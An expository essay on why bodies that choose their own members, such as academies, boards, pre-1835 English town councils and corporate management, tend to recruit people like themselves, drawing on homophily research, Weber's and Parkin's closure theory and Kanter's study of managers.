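# Homosocial reproduction and cultural fit in elite bodies that choose their own members

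## What it means for a body to choose its own members

In co-optation, a body's sitting members fill its vacancies. The fellows of a science academy elect new fellows, senior judges in India select who joins them on the bench, and company directors commonly choose the nominees for new directors before the shareholders vote. Many researchers have argued that such bodies tend to pick people who resemble their current members in sex, schooling, home town or manner, and that they sometimes do so when better candidates are available.

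The economists Moisson and Tirole (2026), in *Meritocracy and Homophily in Collegial Organizations*, add academic departments and cooperatives to the list. They also point out that co-optation is a matter of degree, because even in a hierarchy the person with formal power to hire often gives great weight to what the candidate's future colleagues think. In political sociology, "co-optation" can also mean absorbing an organisation's opponents so that they stop being a threat, but this section does not use the word in that sense.

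### Likeness, liking and fit

Homophily can mean either a pattern, in which people tend to associate with others who resemble them, or a preference for such people. In *Birds of a Feather*, the standard review of the subject, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) mean only the pattern, in which contact between similar people occurs at a higher rate than contact between dissimilar people. In an update twenty years later, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2021) insisted that homophily is not a synonym for similarity or for liking people similar to oneself. Economists often use the word for the preference. In Moisson and Tirole's model, homophily is a benefit that a member draws from each colleague of the same kind. The pattern can arise without the preference, but much loose argument about elite bodies infers one from the other.

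The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter introduced the term "homosocial reproduction" in her 1977 study of corporate managers to describe how people in power fill positions of power with others socially like themselves. Later writers have used the term more broadly. *Working for the Woman?* (Cohen and Huffman 2007), a study of female managers and the gender wage gap, describes it as the tendency of women to hire other women. That definition covers homophily in hiring but leaves out Kanter's narrower idea of a dominant group renewing itself.

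Cultural fit is a candidate's perceived similarity to current members in tastes, background and manner, when used as a reason for selection. Unlike homophily, it is a reason that someone acts on, and the perception behind it may be wrong. McPherson and colleagues report that people tend to assume their friends think as they do, when in fact they never discuss the points on which they disagree.

Similarity can also be surface-level, in visible traits such as sex or race, or deep-level, in outlook, experience and taste. A board of men who all trained at one consultancy might appoint a woman who trained there too, and so become more varied in sex but little more varied in outlook or experience. Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton, who coined the word homophily in 1954, drew a similar but not identical distinction between status homophily (race, sex and age, but also religion, education and occupation)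 and value homophily (attitudes and beliefs). McPherson and colleagues think that similar values often derive from similar social positions, in which case a body that selects for one will tend to get some of the other.

### Taste, information and control

Members may choose people like themselves because they enjoy similar company. Under this taste explanation, a member will accept a weaker candidate who is similar to them if they value the more pleasant company above the lost talent.

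A second explanation does not depend on such a preference. Cornell and Welch (1996) showed that discrimination can arise even when everyone knows that the groups are equally good and employers do not care which group a recruit comes from. This can happen if employers judge people of their own background more accurately and hire the best prospect from a large field. Suppose ten candidates share the selectors' background and ten do not, and true quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The selectors' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.9 for the similar candidates but only 0.5 for the others, because they know less about the others and so keep those estimates closer to the average. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The top estimate will therefore average about 1.4 among the similar candidates and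 0.8 among the rest, so the seat will usually go to someone who shares the selectors' background.

Candidates similar to the selectors have this advantage only when there are few seats and many candidates. If the selectors rejected only the weakest few, the same wide spread of estimates would also put more of these similar candidates at the bottom of the list, and they would be rejected more often than others. Cornell and Welch expected the effect to be most common where quality matters but is hard to observe, which describes most elite bodies fairly well.

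The last explanation is control. Recruits to a self-electing body help to choose later recruits, so members want allies in those votes. Moisson and Tirole show that a majority may pass over a better candidate from the other side because admitting that person could end its control over future appointments, which they call entrenchment. This explanation partly depends on taste, since in their model control is worth having only because members care what kind of colleagues they will get later. They note that members may care for reasons other than sociability, since like-minded colleagues also help them to win ordinary decisions and to share in the organisation's benefits.

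One way to tell these explanations apart is to compare how recruits who only just got in turn out. Selectors who favour their own kind out of taste, or for the sake of votes, hold them to a lower standard, so the weakest of the similar recruits should turn out worse than the weakest of the others. Selectors who merely judge their own kind more accurately should show no such gap. Comparing group averages isn't enough, because they can differ for many other reasons.

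Bank lending offers a cleaner test than most appointments do because a loan has a clear outcome. Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2017), in *Cultural proximity and loan outcomes*, used records from an Indian bank that rotated its officers between branches, so whether borrowers shared an officer's religion or caste changed for reasons unrelated to the borrowers. With an in-group officer, borrowers got more credit and put up less collateral. Their repayment also improved, whereas defaults should have risen if favouritism were the main cause. Repayment stayed better after the officer had moved on, which makes the improvement hard to attribute to personal pressure. Loan sizes also varied more, as expected if officers could tell good risks from bad. Fisman (2018), in *Does your cultural background affect your credit profile?*, concluded that the benefits of information outweighed any taste-based discrimination.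 This finding describes the overall balance in one bank, and some officers may still have favoured their own group.

Spain's entry examinations for the judiciary come closer to the choice of members, because applicants face randomly allocated committees. Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga (2012), in *Do recruiters prefer applicants with similar skills?*, examined all the examinations held between 2003 and 2007 and found that applicants who excelled in the same areas as their examiners were significantly more likely to get in. An earlier version of the study, Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga (2009), suggests that this happened because committee members were more demanding at the stages where they knew more. Examiners are more likely to notice an applicant's weakness in their own subject than in another. There was no sign that they favored similar applicants because they wanted congenial company.

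Another test is to give selectors hard evidence about every candidate, such as test scores, which should weaken a preference that rests on poor information but not one that rests on taste. If the motive is control, Moisson and Tirole predict that a majority with one seat to spare will discriminate more than a comfortable one, and that members who expect to serve longer will discriminate more than those soon to leave. A simple taste for similar company would explain neither pattern. The prediction about thin majorities can reverse, however, if each additional member of one's own group is worth more than the one before. A desire for control should also produce likeness only in traits that predict how people will vote, so a faction fighting for its majority has no reason to care about a candidate's accent unless accent is associated with faction.

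### Why a uniform membership proves little

All of this assumes that a body has favoured people like its members. Its membership list cannot establish that, because the qualified people it could have chosen (the comparison pool) may be just as uniform as its members.

How unusual it is for a body's appointees to share a background depends on how common that background is in the pool. If a proportion *p* of a large pool shares it, and the body picks without regard to it, the chance that at least 9 of 10 appointees share it is 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰. When half the pool shares the background, the chance is about 1%, so 9 such appointees out of 10 would cast doubt on the assumption that the body ignored background. When 80% of the pool shares it, the chance is about 38%, and the same result would be unremarkable.

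But failing to find a bias doesn't show that there is none. *Contact, conflict, or opportunity?* (Cartier van Dissel, Lintner and colleagues, 2026), a study of friendship in Czech classrooms, measures this kind of bias as *q*, the probability that a person would pick someone from their own group if offered one person from each. A *q* of 0.5 means indifference. If *s* is the share of a large pool that resembles the members, the expected share among those chosen is *qs* / [*qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)]. For that share to be 90%, *q* must be 0.9 if half the pool resembles the members, but only about 0.69 if 80% does.

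A body with a strong bias, a *q* of 0.82, would make 9 or more similar appointments out of 10 about 44% of the time from an evenly divided pool, roughly forty times as often as an indifferent body would. From a pool that is 80% similar, it would do so about 91% of the time, less than two and a half times as often as an indifferent body. Ten appointments from a lopsided pool are therefore very weak evidence for or against bias. An observer would need a longer run of appointments or, better, details of the candidates who lost.

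The whole population is usually too wide a pool to compare members with, because most people lack the qualifications, and the comparison will exaggerate the members' bias. A pool can also be too narrow. If the fellows of an academy also sit on the panels that award professorships, and only professors are eligible for the academy, comparing fellows with other professors will miss any favouritism in awarding the professorships.

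### Whom people meet and whom they prefer

Sociologists who study friendship have worked on the same problem for decades. McPherson and colleagues separate baseline homophily, the similarity that random mixing in the available population would produce, from inbreeding homophily, any similarity beyond that. The excess can be large. In an American survey from the 1980s, only 8% of adults who named two or more confidants named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of the share expected if they had chosen at random.

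McPherson and colleagues use "inbreeding homophily" for similarity beyond what chance would produce, and they warn against reading it as preference. It includes the effect of schools, workplaces and clubs, which bring similar people together before anyone chooses a friend. According to one study they review, ties formed in such settings are about twice as homogeneous as chance would make them. Inbreeding homophily also includes similarity on one trait that results from sorting on another. *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026) contains a proof that if people sort perfectly on one characteristic and ignore a second, they will still end up sorted on the second wherever the two are correlated. For example, a court that recruits only from one law school and pays no attention to sex will be mostly male if the school's graduates are.

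Induced homophily is the similarity between associates that would result from random mixing within the groups they already belong to, and choice homophily is any similarity beyond that. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, tried to measure both by following the e-mail of 30,396 students and staff at a large American university over one academic year. Similar people were more likely to begin writing to each other. But most new ties formed between people who already had an acquaintance or a group in common, and among those pairs similarity had much less effect, and sometimes none.

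Meeting and preference also reinforced each other. People with similar interests took the same classes and met each other's friends there, so the people they could meet next were even more similar to them. Kossinets and Watts suggest that a weak preference, compounded in this way, could produce striking segregation, though they did not run simulations to show how weak it could be. Their data also lacked race and social class, where preferences may be stronger. The two mechanisms are also hard to separate. Someone who attends a university full of similar people has limited whom they will meet, but, as *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025) observes, they may have chosen it for that reason.

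The Czech study gives the clearest recent measure of preference separated from opportunity. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues had friendship nominations from nearly 5,000 pupils in 228 classrooms, and administrators rather than pupils had largely decided who was in which class. By gender, *q* was 0.82 for girls and 0.83 for boys. By socio-economic status it was 0.52 and 0.51, which is almost perfect indifference. Ethnicity fell between the two, based on less data. The preference by gender also grew as the other sex became more numerous. The estimates imply a *q* for girls of about 0.72 where boys make up 30% of their classmates and 0.89 where they make up 70%. These figures should not be applied to judges choosing judges, which is very different from adolescents choosing friends. But the study shows that the same people can be strongly partial on one trait and indifferent on another, so in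 elite bodies too, evidence of bias by sex is not evidence of bias by class.

Accounting for the opportunity to meet similar people also lets researchers test whether preferring similar colleagues does any harm. *Homophily and Individual Performance* (Ertug, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2018) examined whom employees turned to for help with their work in the equities division of an investment bank. Senior bankers who favoured similar colleagues performed worse, while among juniors the association with performance was positive or absent. The paper's explanation is that juniors need access to colleagues, which is easier to get from people like themselves, while seniors already have access and need a wider range of information. The result is a correlation from a single firm, but members of elite bodies resemble its senior bankers more than its juniors.

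Departures can also make a group more uniform. McPherson and colleagues cite work on voluntary associations showing that the members least like the rest are the most likely to leave, so a club could admit people evenhandedly and its members could still grow more alike every year. Departures have much less of this effect in bodies whose members serve for life.

For a body that elects its own members, the most useful records cover the steps before the vote. Suppose that 50% of the scientists eligible for an academy share the fellows' background, compared with 80% of those the fellows nominate and 90% of those elected. Most of the increase happens before the vote. Some of it will reflect whom the fellows know, and some will reflect whom they chose to nominate. Separating the two would require a list of the people each fellow knew but did not nominate.

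## Self-electing town councils in England and the theory of social closure

Until 1835 the councils that governed many English towns filled their own vacancies, and a man once chosen usually kept his seat for life. Parliament then let ratepayers, the householders who paid local taxes, elect the councillors. Because the rule changed while the townspeople stayed the same, comparing the councils before and after gives a rough test of whether co-optation makes a body uniform. The councils also fit the theory of social closure, which explains how groups restrict access to rewards or positions by excluding people they define as outsiders.

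### Weber on open and closed relationships

The theory starts from a few pages of *Economy and Society*, the unfinished treatise of the German sociologist Max Weber. In those pages, published in English translation as *Open and Closed Relationships*, Weber (1947) calls a social relationship open if its rules let in anyone who wishes to take part and is able to. It is closed to the degree that its rules exclude certain people, limit their participation or attach conditions to it. The conditions he lists include entrance tests, periods of probation, the purchase of a share, birth, and the election of new members by ballot.

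Members want their group open when they expect newcomers to improve existing members' position, and closed when they expect to gain more from a monopoly. The same group can switch between the two, as in Weber's examples of guilds and ancient city-states, which recruited when they needed numbers to secure their power and restricted entry when they wanted to protect the value of membership.

Max Weber gives three main motives for closing a group to outsiders. Members may want to maintain quality, and with it their prestige, or they may face a shortage of either goods to consume or opportunities to earn. The concern for quality usually accompanies one of the shortages. So a body that defends its selectiveness as a matter of standards may be sincere and still be protecting something scarce.

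Weber thought that almost any trait could mark the outsiders. Koch (2003), in *Closure Theory and Citizenship*, quotes a later passage of *Economy and Society* in which one group of competitors uses an externally identifiable characteristic of its rivals, such as race, language, religion or social origin, as a pretext for trying to exclude them. This motive differs from a preference for similar company. A town's bakers might exclude bakers of another faith only because they want fewer competitors. If so, they should relax the ban when trade is good, and look for another pretext if all their rivals convert.

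When a group closes off an advantage to outsiders, its members may compete freely for it, as stockbrokers do for business inside an exchange, or the group may ration it. Individual members may also appropriate it permanently, in which case Weber calls it a "right". In his terms, a right that passes by inheritance is "property", and property that the holder can transfer to anyone is "free property".

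Weber noticed that this last step partly reopens the group if a member can sell his place to whomever he likes, since any outsider with the money can get in. The group stays closed only if the existing members must approve the buyer. In a self-electing council with life membership, each man was secure in his seat but could not hand it on without his colleagues' consent.

### Parkin's two directions of closure

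Weber said little about how excluded people respond, remarking only that exclusion may provoke a reaction. The British sociologist Frank Parkin made that reaction half of his theory in *Marxism and Class Theory* (1979). He divided closure into exclusion, by which a group protects its privileges against people below it, and usurpation, by which people below try to win a larger share from those above. *Social Life as Collective Struggle* (Mackert, 2021) quotes Parkin's examples of usurpation, such as strikes, marches and sit-ins. These tactics rely on mobilising many people in public and often come close to breaking the law, whereas the law usually supports exclusion.

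A group can practise usurpation and exclusion at once, which Parkin called dual closure. A craft union does this when it strikes against its employers for higher wages (usurpation) and keeps women out of the trade (exclusion). Tholen (2016), in *Symbolic closure*, objects that Parkin overlooked how people can also use both tactics against others within their own group. In his account, graduates do this when they compete over whose degree counts as a sign of talent.

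Parkin also distinguished two kinds of criteria for exclusion. Collectivist criteria, such as birth, religion and race, shut out everyone in a category regardless of personal merit. Individualist criteria, such as credentials and property, apply to each person separately, so in principle an outsider can meet them and an insider's child can fail. In practice, families work hard to keep their children from failing. Brown (1995), in *Cultural Capital and Social Exclusion*, describes a tension in capitalist democracies between commitment to an open society and the wish to pass privileges on to one's family.

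According to Koch, Parkin argued that wherever a group had used race, religion, language or sex as a basis for closure, the state had already defined the excluded people as legally inferior. Koch accepts that the state is important but points out that Parkin never asked what happens when it withdraws that definition. He hypothesizes that the excluding group is then in a weaker position and can either continue the exclusion by indirect means or come to terms with the people it has excluded. Koch developed the idea for Northern Ireland, but it applies just as well to religious minorities in English towns after 1828.

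### Does the theory explain exclusion or only describe it?

In a 1980 review of *Marxism and Class Theory* in the London Review of Books, the philosopher G. A. Cohen criticised the basis of Parkin's scheme. He argued that "usurpationary closure" contradicts itself, because closure means restricting access and usurpation is an attack on restrictions. He also thought Parkin had the explanation backwards in identifying classes by what they do, which makes a class dominant because it excludes. Cohen held that a class can exclude because it is already dominant, and that its position has to be described before its behaviour can be explained.

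Parkin could answer the complaint about words by dropping the phrase, losing only some neatness. The other complaint is harder to answer. A self-electing council could exclude people because a royal charter had given it the power to fill its seats, and that power existed before any particular act of exclusion. But Parkin could reply that a position of this kind survives only through repeated exclusion. If a Tory council had filled every vacancy with opponents for twenty years, the Tories would have lost their dominance even though the charter had not changed. In such bodies, at least, a dominant group's position allows it to exclude others, which in turn preserves that position.

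The sociologist Raymond Murphy accepted the closure approach but thought it incomplete. In *The structure of closure*, Murphy (1984) argues that the central weakness of earlier theories is their neglect of how different sets of exclusionary rules relate to one another. Listing property, credentials, race and religion side by side doesn't show which rule supports the others, or which would have to be removed before outsiders could get in.

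Parkin has a partial answer, since he did not treat all means of exclusion as equal. He considered property and professional credentials the main ones under capitalism, and he gave the state a special role in marking out victims. But he offered no general way to work out which rule depends on which. In a single institution, we can sometimes find out by observing what happens when one rule disappears and another remains. The English councils allow this comparison because they lost their religious test seven years before they lost the power to elect themselves.

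A different problem, according to Mackert, is that Weber, Parkin and Murphy all take group solidarity for granted. People who share a grievance or a privilege do not automatically act together. He draws on a 1969 article by Gertrude Neuwirth, who argued that a weak group must close its own community before it can resist, and that dominant groups may prevent it from doing so. On this view, the excluded need some organisation of their own, with a boundary and a sense of who belongs.

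### The councils before 1835

From here on, the facts about English towns come from general historical knowledge, not a cited source, and the exact counts should be checked against the royal commission's report and histories of Leicester.

An English municipal corporation was a legal body, created or confirmed by royal charter, that owned town property, appointed local officials and often supplied the magistrates. In some boroughs the freemen, who had inherited, earned or bought membership of the town, could vote for the council. In many others the council chose its own members. Some corporations also strongly influenced who represented the town in Parliament, because they could create freemen, who could vote in parliamentary elections.

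The Whig government set up a royal commission in 1833 to investigate town corporations. It examined 285 places and found working corporations in 246. Its 1835 report complained that corporations existed apart from the communities around them, and that inhabitants distrusted self-elected councils that were under no popular control. It described corporations that spent money meant for the town on their members' comforts or on party politics.

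The commissioners were hardly neutral. Most were Whigs or Radicals, and their secretary, Joseph Parkes, was a Radical solicitor and political organiser. One commissioner, the historian Francis Palgrave, refused to sign the report and published a protest. Their judgements about waste and corruption therefore need some discounting. Their account of how each council filled its seats is more reliable, because charters and by-laws set out the method and opponents could check them.

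The Municipal Corporations Act of 1835 replaced the old councils in 178 boroughs. Male ratepayers who met a residence requirement elected councillors for three years, with a third of the seats up for election each year. The House of Lords secured one concession to the old system. The councillors elected aldermen, who served for six years and made up a quarter of each council. In many boroughs, a party with a small majority among the councillors enlarged it by choosing aldermen from its own side.

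### Dissenters after the legal bar went

Dissenters were Protestants who worshipped outside the Church of England, such as Baptists, Independents and Unitarians. The Corporation Act of 1661 required anyone elected to municipal office to have taken communion in the Church of England within the previous year. Some Dissenters took it occasionally to qualify, and from the eighteenth century Parliament regularly passed Indemnity Acts that protected many who had not. Some Dissenters could therefore hold office, but the law still marked them as second-class subjects, as Parkin's argument about the state requires.

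Parliament repealed the religious test in 1828 and replaced it with a declaration that the office-holder would not use his position to injure the established Church, which most Dissenters could readily make. If the law had been what kept them off councils, they should have begun to join as seats fell vacant.

Closed Tory corporations mostly did not elect Dissenters. Leicester's corporation remained Tory and Anglican until its abolition, although the town had a large and prosperous Dissenting population. The members needed no rule against Dissenters as long as they could choose someone else each time. This is the indirect course in Koch's hypothesis. It also gives a specific answer to Murphy's question about how rules relate, since in these towns self-election could exclude Dissenters without the religious test.

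However, council members served for life, so the absence of Dissenters after seven years might reflect a lack of vacancies. The strength of the evidence depends on how many seats were filled and what share of the qualified men were Dissenters. Suppose that a council filled 20 seats between 1828 and 1835 without regard to religion. If Dissenters made up 30% of the qualified men, the probability of choosing none would be 0.7²⁰, which is less than one in a thousand. If they made up only 10%, the probability would be about 12%, and their absence would be weak evidence of exclusion. Leicester was probably closer to the first case, because Dissenters were prominent among its bankers and hosiery manufacturers, the kinds of men councils usually recruited.

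### Leicester before and after the first election

Leicester's old corporation, which had 24 aldermen and 48 common councillors, was openly partisan. In the 1820s it created hundreds of honorary freemen, chosen for their Tory sympathies, to influence parliamentary elections, and it went into debt to support its side in the 1826 election. This fits well with Weber's remark about guilds, since the corporation expanded the body of freemen when it needed numbers for security but kept the council closed.

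Leicester's ratepayers voted for their council for the first time in December 1835. Reformers, the local alliance of Whigs and Radicals, won 38 of the 42 elected seats, and the Tories won the other four. The new council's first mayor was Thomas Paget, a Unitarian banker. Unitarians reject the doctrine of the Trinity and were a small minority even among Dissenters, yet their chapel, the Great Meeting, supplied so many of the early mayors that people nicknamed it the Mayors' Nest.

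| | Old corporation | Council elected in December 1835 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | Sitting members | Ratepayers chose councillors, who chose aldermen |
| Length of service | Usually life | Three years for councillors, six for aldermen |
| Size | 72 | 56, of whom 42 were councillors |
| Politics | Tory | 38 of the 42 councillors were Reformers |
| Religion | Anglican | Dissenters prominent, Unitarians especially |

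The Great Meeting is also relevant to Mackert's complaint about solidarity. When their chance came, Leicester's Dissenters were already organised in congregations with membership rolls, regular meetings, wealthy leaders and a long memory of exclusion. Poorer townspeople, many of them framework knitters who made stockings at home, had grievances at least as serious, but they were much less organised, often had no municipal vote, and gained far less from the change.

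### How much the change of rule proves

The speed of Leicester's reversal is good evidence that self-election had kept in office a council the ratepayers would not have chosen. The town's religious make-up and its supply of able men cannot have changed much in the few months between the Act and the election, so a shortage of Reformers fit to serve does not explain what had kept them off the old council.

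Leicester is weaker evidence that self-election causes uniformity, because the elected council was also very uniform. Reformers held about 90% of the elected seats, and their share of the vote was almost certainly lower. Each ward returned several councillors, and a voter could support as many candidates as there were seats. If people vote by party under this rule, a party with 55% support in every ward wins every seat. The council was still lopsided, but the cause was now the voting rule instead of the members' choice of new members.

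Nottingham's old corporation also largely filled its own seats, but Whigs and Dissenters controlled it despite the religious test. Self-election therefore preserved whichever group had gained control first, rather than inherently favouring Tories or Anglicans. One would expect this if members wanted allies in later votes, but also if they simply preferred people like themselves. In Leicester, religion was a good guide to party, so the two motives cannot be separated using the record of appointments. The treatment of Anglican Reformers would be a better test. A council that cared only about religion should have admitted some of them, while one that cared about control should have excluded them along with the Dissenters.

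Several other things changed in 1835 besides who chose the councillors. Life membership ended, so every seat came up at once and voters could remove men who had joined decades earlier. The commission had just publicised the failings of the old corporations, and the first elections gave opponents a chance to punish them. The Reform Act of 1832 had also widened the parliamentary vote and mobilised the Reformers. In calmer times, the Tories might have won more than four seats.

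Later events help to separate the temporary causes from the lasting ones. Liverpool's ratepayers also replaced a closed Tory corporation with Reformers in 1835, but they brought the Tories back in 1841 after a bitter dispute over religious teaching in the council's schools. Leicester kept its Liberal majority for generations. An elected council could thus stay in one party's hands for as long as a self-electing one, but only while the voters continued to agree. The clearest effect of self-election was to deny the town a way to change its council when opinion changed.

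The Act ended self-election and changed which men of property governed the town, but the governors' sex and, to a large extent, their wealth stayed the same. The new councils consisted entirely of men, as the old ones had, and a property qualification kept out the poor. Self-election cannot explain these similarities, since they persisted without it.

### Is cultural fit a collectivist criterion?

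Parkin's distinction between individualist and collectivist exclusion is hard to apply when selectors judge candidates by cultural fit. This criterion looks individualist because selectors meet each candidate, no category is formally barred, and two people from the same family may receive different verdicts. But much of what selectors notice comes from a candidate's upbringing, which varies with class, religion and ethnicity.

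Tholen describes how Brown used Parkin's terms to analyse this kind of selection. Brown agreed that closure had shifted from collective to individual rules, but he thought the individual rules needed a closer look. As more people obtained degrees, a degree on its own stopped setting a candidate apart. Employers looked for "personality packages" that combined credentials with skills and charisma and suited the organisation's culture. Privileged families were well placed to supply their children with all of these, so selection by individual criteria still favoured some social groups over others.

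The old religious test shows that the two kinds of criterion were never fully separate. The Corporation Act required a man to have taken communion in the past year. This was a test of individual conduct, and a Dissenter could pass it by conforming for a day, but its purpose was to keep a category of people out of office. After the test was repealed in 1828, a closed council could reach much the same result without one by finding some other man more suitable at each vacancy.

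Whether fit is a collectivist criterion therefore depends on how a body treats outsiders who have the right manner and insiders who lack it. If an outsider who has learned the members' tastes and speech does as well as someone who grew up with them, the criterion is individualist, though harder for outsiders to meet. If selectors still find that outsider unsuitable but forgive awkwardness in a colleague's son, they are applying a collectivist criterion, even though they assess candidates individually. Evidence from hiring in elite firms bears on which is more common.

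The difference also affects how excluded people can respond. An explicit bar gives them a common grievance and a law to campaign against, as the Corporation Act did for Dissenters. When members instead judge candidates one by one on fit, each rejected candidate is led to see the fault as personal. By Mackert's reasoning, this should make it harder for those rejected to see themselves as a group and act together.

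## Managers in an American corporation: Kanter's study

In *Men and Women of the Corporation* (1977), Rosabeth Moss Kanter explained how managers who judge candidates one at a time, with no rule against any group, can still keep choosing people like themselves. She argued that much of what managers do is uncertain and hard to measure, so they want colleagues they can trust, and they find it easiest to trust people who resemble them.

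### Indsco and its managers

Kanter studied one large American multinational under the pseudonym Indsco. According to Brewis and Pecis (2019) in *Rosabeth Moss Kanter*, she chose it because it was large and influential and claimed to be socially conscious. The firm was already trying to bring women into management.

Women nevertheless held fewer than 10% of its managerial and professional jobs, and none of them reported to a corporate officer. In *On the Shoulders of Giants*, Anna Wahl retells Kanter's description of the headquarters, where the men wore dark tailored suits and almost all the women were secretaries. Groups of men ate at tables with waitress service, while women tended to use the cafeteria. Many of the men had never dealt with a woman who was not a secretary or a wife.

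Kanter observed and interviewed people in the firm. Zimmer (1988), in *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace*, points out that Kanter drew her conclusions about women's small numbers from this one case, without testing them in other organisations or comparing work groups inside Indsco. The same limit applies to her account of selection. Kanter thought her conclusions also held for government bureaucracies and school systems. A 1977 notice in Kirkus Reviews quotes her as extending them to "wherever there is a large administrative apparatus that is hierarchically organized."

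Elliott and Smith, in *Race, Gender, and Workplace Power* (2004), trace the idea behind "homosocial reproduction" to an earlier book, *The Conduct of the Corporation* (1962), in which the sociologist Wilbert Moore wrote of "bureaucratic kinship systems." The metaphor likens a corporation to a family that continues itself through appointments instead of births. "Homosocial" refers to social ties between people of the same sex. The word suited Indsco, but Kanter's reasoning applies to likeness of any kind, and Elliott and Smith apply it to race as well.

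### From uncertain work to likeness

A payroll clerk's mistakes soon show up in people's pay, but a manager who cuts prices in one region may wait years to learn whether the decision was right, and even then sales may have changed for other reasons. According to Elliott and Smith's summary of Kanter, this uncertainty increases with rank. Senior managers often cannot say how to achieve the firm's goals, or even what counts as good performance.

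Superiors can't write rules for work of this kind or check it against a clear result, so they have to leave it to a manager whose judgment they trust. They also need someone who understands them quickly, because senior managers depend on one another and often have to discuss vague matters in a hurry.

Managers cannot measure trustworthiness directly before appointing someone, so they rely on social similarity. They expect someone with their own background to understand hints and react to trouble much as they would. Choosing such people makes an unpredictable job feel more predictable. Once enough managers choose this way, similarity becomes a condition of entry, and people who lack it never get the chance to show they can be trusted.

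This mechanism combines two of the explanations introduced earlier, information and taste. Managers believe they can better predict people like themselves, and they want to avoid the strain of dealing with people who are different. But if similar managers really do understand one another faster, likeness might also improve their work, and a firm could gain by appointing a slightly weaker candidate who resembles the rest.

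Similarity is a doubtful basis for trust. The Indian loan officers in Fisman and colleagues' study seemed to know more about borrowers from their own group, since those borrowers repaid better. Friends, however, tend to overestimate how much they agree. Kanter's managers would have made the same appointments whether they judged people like themselves accurately or merely felt comfortable with them.

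Kanter's argument implies that selectors should favour similar people more strongly where work is more uncertain, and therefore at higher ranks. It also implies that this preference should weaken when a firm finds a good way to measure performance, which would not happen if the selectors' motive were control.

Rank is only a rough measure of how uncertain a manager's work is. Senior posts also carry more power and pay, which might better explain any greater similarity among senior managers. Studies that measure the uncertainty of the work therefore test Kanter's explanation more directly than studies that compare ranks.

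### Who works under whom

Elliott and Smith used face-to-face interviews, carried out between 1992 and 1994, with 3,480 white, black and Latino men and women employed in Atlanta, Boston and Los Angeles. They classed employees who supervised someone and had a say over pay, hiring or firing as managers, those who only supervised as supervisors, and the rest as workers. They counted a superior as similar if he or she shared both the employee's sex and the employee's race or ethnicity.

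Elliott and Smith first checked whether disadvantage grew with rank. Before any adjustment, black men had about the same odds as white men of being a supervisor rather than a worker, but only 0.45 times the odds of being a manager rather than a supervisor. Most other groups also fell further behind white men at the upper step. After adjustment for education, experience and type of workplace, only black women still fell further behind, with 0.43 times white men's odds of being a manager rather than a supervisor. This is limited support for the prediction about seniority. The adjustment may also hide part of the effect, because superiors' earlier choices affect who gains experience and in what type of workplace.

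To test the effect of likeness, Elliott and Smith looked at people who had changed jobs in the previous five years. The results fit the pattern Kanter's argument predicts. White men in this group had about twice the odds of being a manager rather than a supervisor if their superior was also a white man, but a white male superior made no clear difference to their odds of being a supervisor rather than a worker.

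But some of that doubling would appear even if white men favoured nobody. In the survey, white men oversaw 59% of managers and only 41% of supervisors, so employees who reported to a white man were more likely to be managers. Across all employees with a superior, the odds of being a manager rather than a supervisor were about twice as high under a white man as under anyone else. That figure includes white male employees, but the pattern also holds for white women alone. They were more often managers under superiors unlike themselves, and 86% of those superiors were white men.

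Elliott and Smith concluded that black men, Latinos and black women gained about as much from having superiors like themselves as white men did. They based this on the lack of statistically significant differences between the groups, but the estimates are too imprecise to support it. For black men, the estimated difference was large enough to cancel the advantage white men gained, and its margin of error also included no difference.

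Their stronger evidence is a simple count of how often each group had the chance to choose managers and, separately, how often the managers under it were similar.

| Group of the superior | Share of all managers overseen | Share of those managers who were similar | Similar pairs as a share of all managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59% | 46% | 27% |
| White women | 19% | 45% | 9% |
| Black men | 8% | 39% | 3% |
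| Black women | 7% | 50% | 4% |
| Latinos | 6% | 58% | 4% |

No Latina in the survey oversaw a manager. The figures for black and Latino superiors come from only 19 to 26 managers each, so the differences between them mean little. Still, white men stood out for how many managers they oversaw, not for how likely those managers were to be similar to them. If every group favours its own equally, the group that holds most of the senior posts will gain the most, and it can keep its lead without being more prejudiced than the others.

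A superior in a segregated workplace may have only similar candidates to choose from, and so may choose someone similar without favouring them. Elliott and Smith acknowledge that they could not fully separate preference from this kind of segregation.

Elliott and Smith also checked whether white men rose more easily alongside similar colleagues, which is closer to what happens in a body that chooses its own members, and found no such benefit. Their measure was rough because it combined employees' reports of their co-workers' race with the usual sex of people in that occupation locally. The main analysis also left out anyone without a superior, which excluded the very top of each organisation. Elliott and Smith thought that choosing similar colleagues might matter more in the senior posts of large corporations like Indsco. Their survey therefore supports Kanter's account of how bosses choose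 subordinates, but provides little evidence about how directors choose other directors.

### Uncertain work in law firms

In *Work Uncertainty and the Promotion of Professional Women* (2006), the sociologist Elizabeth Gorman directly tested whether the uncertainty of the work was related to women's chances of promotion. She described the study in a talk reported in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Gender Influences Law Firm Hiring, Promotion, Sociology Professor Says*. She rated the practice of each firm in a 1995 sample of American law firms on three sources of uncertainty: how many types of work one lawyer handled, how much professional judgement the work needed, and how much lawyers had to deal with other parties. Where any of these was greater, promotions were less likely to go to women.

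Gorman's reasoning differs a little from Kanter's. When partners estimate an associate's ability, they give more weight to their beliefs about men and women in general if past results are a poor guide. Suppose partners believe men are better lawyers by 1 point on average, and a man and a woman have identical records. If the partners give the record and their general belief equal weight, they will rate the man 0.5 points higher. If the work is so uncertain that they give the record only a fifth of the weight, they will rate him 0.8 points higher.

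This calculation involves stereotypes but not the candidates' similarity to the partner, so a female partner who shared the belief would rate the two candidates as a male partner would. Under Kanter's mechanism, the partners' own sex should matter because they trust people like themselves. Gorman found that women's disadvantage in work needing a lot of judgement was especially large where more of the partners were men. This finding favours Kanter because a stereotype shared equally by all partners would not produce that difference, though male partners might hold the stereotype more strongly.

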